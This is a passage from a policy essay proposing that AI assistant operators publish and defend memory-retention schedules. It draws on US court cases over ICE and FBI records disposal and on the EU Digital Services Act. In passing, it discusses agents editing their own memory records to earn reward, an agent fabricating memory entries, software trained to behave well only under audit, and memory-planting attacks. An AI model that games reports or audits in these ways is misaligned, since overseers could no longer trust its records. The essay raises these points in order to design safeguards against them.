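In October 2015, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked the National Archives to approve a schedule for eleven kinds of records about people in ICE custody. Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounted what followed in his *Memorandum Opinion* (2021), which concerned six of the eleven.

| Records | ICE's first proposal | After public comments | Ruling in 2021 |
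|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual abuse and assault files | 20 years | 25 years | Approval set aside |
| Reviews of deaths | Permanent | 20 years for one set, permanent for another | Approval of the 20-year set set aside |
| Solitary and other segregation files | 3 years | 7 years | Approval set aside |
| Calls to a detention hotline | 5 years | 7 years | Approval set aside |
| Weekly monitoring reports | 3 years | 3 years | Approval set aside |
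| Escape reports | 7 years | 7 years | Approval upheld |

The first review weakened the schedule. ICE had offered to keep the death reviews permanently, but an appraiser at the Archives replied that around 50 years would do. ICE then proposed 20. In a four-page 2017 memo, the appraiser recommended approving the schedule and dismissed most of the disputed records as having "little or no research value".

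When the Archives published the proposal that July, it received about 25,000 comments, 23,758 of them through a petition from the American Civil Liberties Union. It lengthened several of the retention periods and made one of two overlapping sets of death reviews permanent. In a second round of comments in 2019, two professors at Durham University submitted a paper they had written using the kind of documents ICE wanted to destroy. The Archives replied, without giving a reason, that researchers would use the records soon rather than many years later. It approved the schedule in December.

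*Success of Lawsuit Challenging ICE Records Disposition* (American Historical Association, 2021) lists the plaintiffs as the association, a second historians' society and the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington. Mehta wrote that he might have accepted the Archives' brief conclusions if nobody had disputed them. But once people had explained why the records were valuable, the Archives had to explain why it disagreed. He sent five kinds of record back for reconsideration. The escape reports stayed on the schedule because nobody had commented on their research value.

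Mehta added that the Archives had misjudged immigration records before. Historians now consider some files from the era of the Chinese Exclusion Act invaluable, but others no longer exist because officials thought they had little future value.

A ruling on one rule can affect other rules, unlike a correction to a single entry. Eleven days after Greene's decision, the CIA's *Records Management* (1980) warned the agency's records managers that the decision might matter to them too. The American Historical Association (2021) and other groups soon cited Mehta's ruling to oppose a similar schedule at another border agency.

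### What the challengers had and Ana lacks

Both challenges required *notice*, meaning that people had to learn a rule existed. In the FBI case they learned from the press and from released files, and by then much of the material was gone. The challengers also needed *standing*, the legal right to bring a case, which the courts gave to people who had an interest in the records but didn't own them. The agencies had to give *reasons*, and a *reviewer* could reject a rule if the reasons were missing or poor.

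Ana can find out that her assistant keeps what is "relevant", but not how it decides what is relevant. The GDPR gives her rights over the data a company holds about her, but it doesn't give a bereavement charity a way to object that the software discards too many memories about deaths.

The judges in both cases asked whether the agency had considered the people affected and explained its decision, but they declined to decide which records should be kept. This kind of review suits a value judgment because the reviewer doesn't need to know the right ratio of harm to benefit, and only has to require the company to state and defend the ratio it chose.

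In both cases the main danger was destroying records. An assistant can also harm Ana by keeping something, so its operator would have to justify what it keeps as well as what it drops.

### What the Digital Services Act covers

The European Union already regulates selection rules in recommender systems. Under the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, platforms must explain the main parameters behind their recommendations and how important each one is. The law firm Freshfields notes that they needn't list every parameter or give its exact weight. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" from their algorithms and offer a version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling (Verfassungsblog, 2023). They must undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data.

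One chat assistant now falls under these rules. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" and gave it until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, calls this a first for an AI chatbot. That round did not include Gemini or Claude.

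It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the DSA designation covers. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), the designation rests on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many chats don't involve a web search. They think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the Commission hasn't decided.

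Whether memory is covered is even less certain. The case for covering it is strongest when it affects a search, as when ChatGPT uses what it remembers about a user's diet to word a query about restaurants.

| Duty | Does it apply to ChatGPT's search from January 2027? | What it might mean for memory |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the main parameters | No, search engines are exempt | Nothing |
| Offer an option without profiling | Yes | Searches that ignore remembered details |
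| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Yes | A study of how memory affects health advice or minors |
| Independent audit | Yes | An outside check of that study |
| Researcher access | Yes, for research on systemic risks | Data on searches that used memories |

The exemption in the first row removes the duty that most resembles publishing a schedule. The systemic risks that the Commission lists, such as harm to minors, elections or public security, also don't closely match the harm from a rule that serves many people slightly badly. If memories make an assistant sycophantic about medicines, that might count as a risk to health, but dropping the memory of a user's bereavement probably wouldn't. OpenAI must include its advertising system in its assessment of these risks, which could help outsiders learn how memories affect ads.

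### What an operator could be required to do

A company could publish a schedule for memory much as an agency does for files. This invented one covers Ana's five disclosures:

| What the user mentions | What the assistant keeps | For how long | Error the company treats as worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| How she likes answers | The wish and the task it came from | Until she changes it | Forgetting |
| A death in the family | The event and what she says it changed | Until she deletes it | Forgetting |
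| A belief the assistant disputed | The belief and the correction | One year | Losing the correction |
| A plan or complaint | The statement and its date | Three months after she last raises it | Being out of date |
| A past addiction | Nothing, unless she asks | Not applicable | An unwelcome reminder |

The last column makes the value judgment explicit, so people can dispute it. Someone who cares more about getting a timely warning about a medicine than about avoiding an awkward moment could object to the last row, even if the assistant had never given them a bad answer.

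The two court cases and the European law suggest five duties for the operator:

1. Publish the schedule, and announce significant changes before they take effect.
2. Invite comments, and answer the substantial ones with reasons that refer to users' interests as well as the product's.
3. Test the software on invented users, and publish how often it departs from the schedule and for whom.
4. Accept complaints about the rule from users and from groups that represent them, without requiring proof that a particular entry was wrong.
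5. Give an independent reviewer access to the prompts, scores and training rewards, and reconsider the rule if the reviewer finds its reasons inadequate.

The third duty matters more for an assistant than for an archive. An official can usually tell an escape report from a death review, but a language model has to recognize a bereavement from passing remarks, and it will miss some. Without test results, a schedule would describe only what the company intended.

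In August 2026, Anthropic widened Claude's memory beyond work. Early notice would also have let users question that choice before the software began recording details about their relatives.

### Proposals for agent memory

Most of the rules that researchers have proposed for AI memory also concern the entries. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) sets out four principles for agents that remember what they have done. Users should be able to understand the memories, and to add or delete them. The memories should be stored so that users can separate them from the rest of the system, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit them.

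The last principle guards against cheating. If an agent is rewarded based on its own account of its work, changing the record may be easier than doing the work better. DeChant accepts that software has to shape a memory when creating it, but wants the agent to leave it unchanged afterwards. ChatGPT's background rewriting would break this principle, while Mem0's newer approach of only adding memories comes closer to it. However, an assistant could follow all four principles and still never record the death of Ana's brother. She could add it herself only if she noticed it was missing.

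*Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) deals with selection directly, though for teams of AI agents that share a memory. It distinguishes four ways to decide what enters that memory: admitting everything, applying written principles automatically, using measurable tests, or having a person or committee approve each candidate. Tests are poor at selecting for good judgment, and written principles miss whatever their authors left out. Human approval can catch more, but it is slow and introduces the approver's biases.

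Cuadros and colleagues draw their evidence from one running system. Before it had an approval process, three plausible but false entries stayed in a memory file until an audit found them. After the process began, an agent still fabricated something, and the operator responded by approving a new rule about when agents should abstain. Cuadros and colleagues didn't compare the system with one that lacked human approval, so the examples show that the process can work but not that it works better.

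Approving each entry would be impractical for a consumer assistant. Dash and colleagues' study found an average of about 32 entries per person, so a million users would have about 32 million. At ten seconds each, checking them would take about 89,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 50 people, who would be reading strangers' private information. It makes more sense for an outside body to approve the schedule and for Ana to confirm the few entries that could hurt her most.

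Cuadros and colleagues also want rejected candidates and replaced versions to remain open to inspection. Information about Ana's drinking shouldn't be kept this way, for the reasons that apply to any permanent log. But the practice suits the schedule, because old versions of a rule contain nobody's secrets and let outsiders see when and why the company changed it.

### Privacy, secrecy, cost, gaming and fairness

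Checking a rule might expose the people it affects. The appeals judges faced this problem in the FBI case and held that archivists needed permission from the FBI's director or the president to inspect tax returns, grand jury material and surveillance records. The archivists could still examine the schedule and the reasons for it. A reviewer of an assistant could likewise examine the selection rule and the reasons for it, and test the rule on invented users. This is a compromise, because Greene had good reason to doubt people who judged files they had never seen. Histories that users agreed to donate, like those in Dash and colleagues' study, would give the reviewer some real conversations.

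Companies may regard their prompts and formulas as trade secrets. Some memory developers already publish theirs, so openness needn't ruin a business, but a large company might have more to lose. The European rule for platforms, which requires them to disclose the main parameters but not the exact weights, is a reasonable model for public disclosure. A reviewer would need more detail. In the earlier scoring example, switching the decay from hours to days reversed the ranking, but a public list of parameters would include "recency" in both cases.

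The 17-member task force shows how expensive a review can become. Part of the expense came from decades of neglect, and the appeals judges expected that an agency with a sound schedule would rarely have to repeat the work. Reviews of assistants might have to be repeated more often, since OpenAI has replaced its memory system twice in little more than two years. A regulator could limit full reviews to major changes and to services above a size threshold, as the Digital Services Act does, but small developers would then escape full review even if their rules were worse.

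Gaming is a more serious worry, because a company could train its software to do well on the audit and behave differently elsewhere. The FBI's history suggests that the reviewer should choose the test cases, keep them secret and change them often, which the archivists who accepted 76 preselected files didn't do. Publishing a rule might also help outsiders plant memories by wording text to fit it. Secrecy is a weak defense, since researchers have already planted preferences in assistants' memories, but the risk is still a good reason to keep exact thresholds out of the public version.

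The hardest objection is that one schedule can't suit everyone. The schedule could set only the defaults and let each user change any row, but many people never change defaults, so the same schedule would still apply to all of them.

Public comments won't necessarily make those defaults fair. Nearly all the comments on the detention records came through one organization's petition, and records that nobody spoke up for got no protection. People with a well-organized patient group would probably get a careful answer about how an assistant treats their condition. Someone who once mentioned that her brother had died has no such group, so the company would have to seek out and ask people like her.
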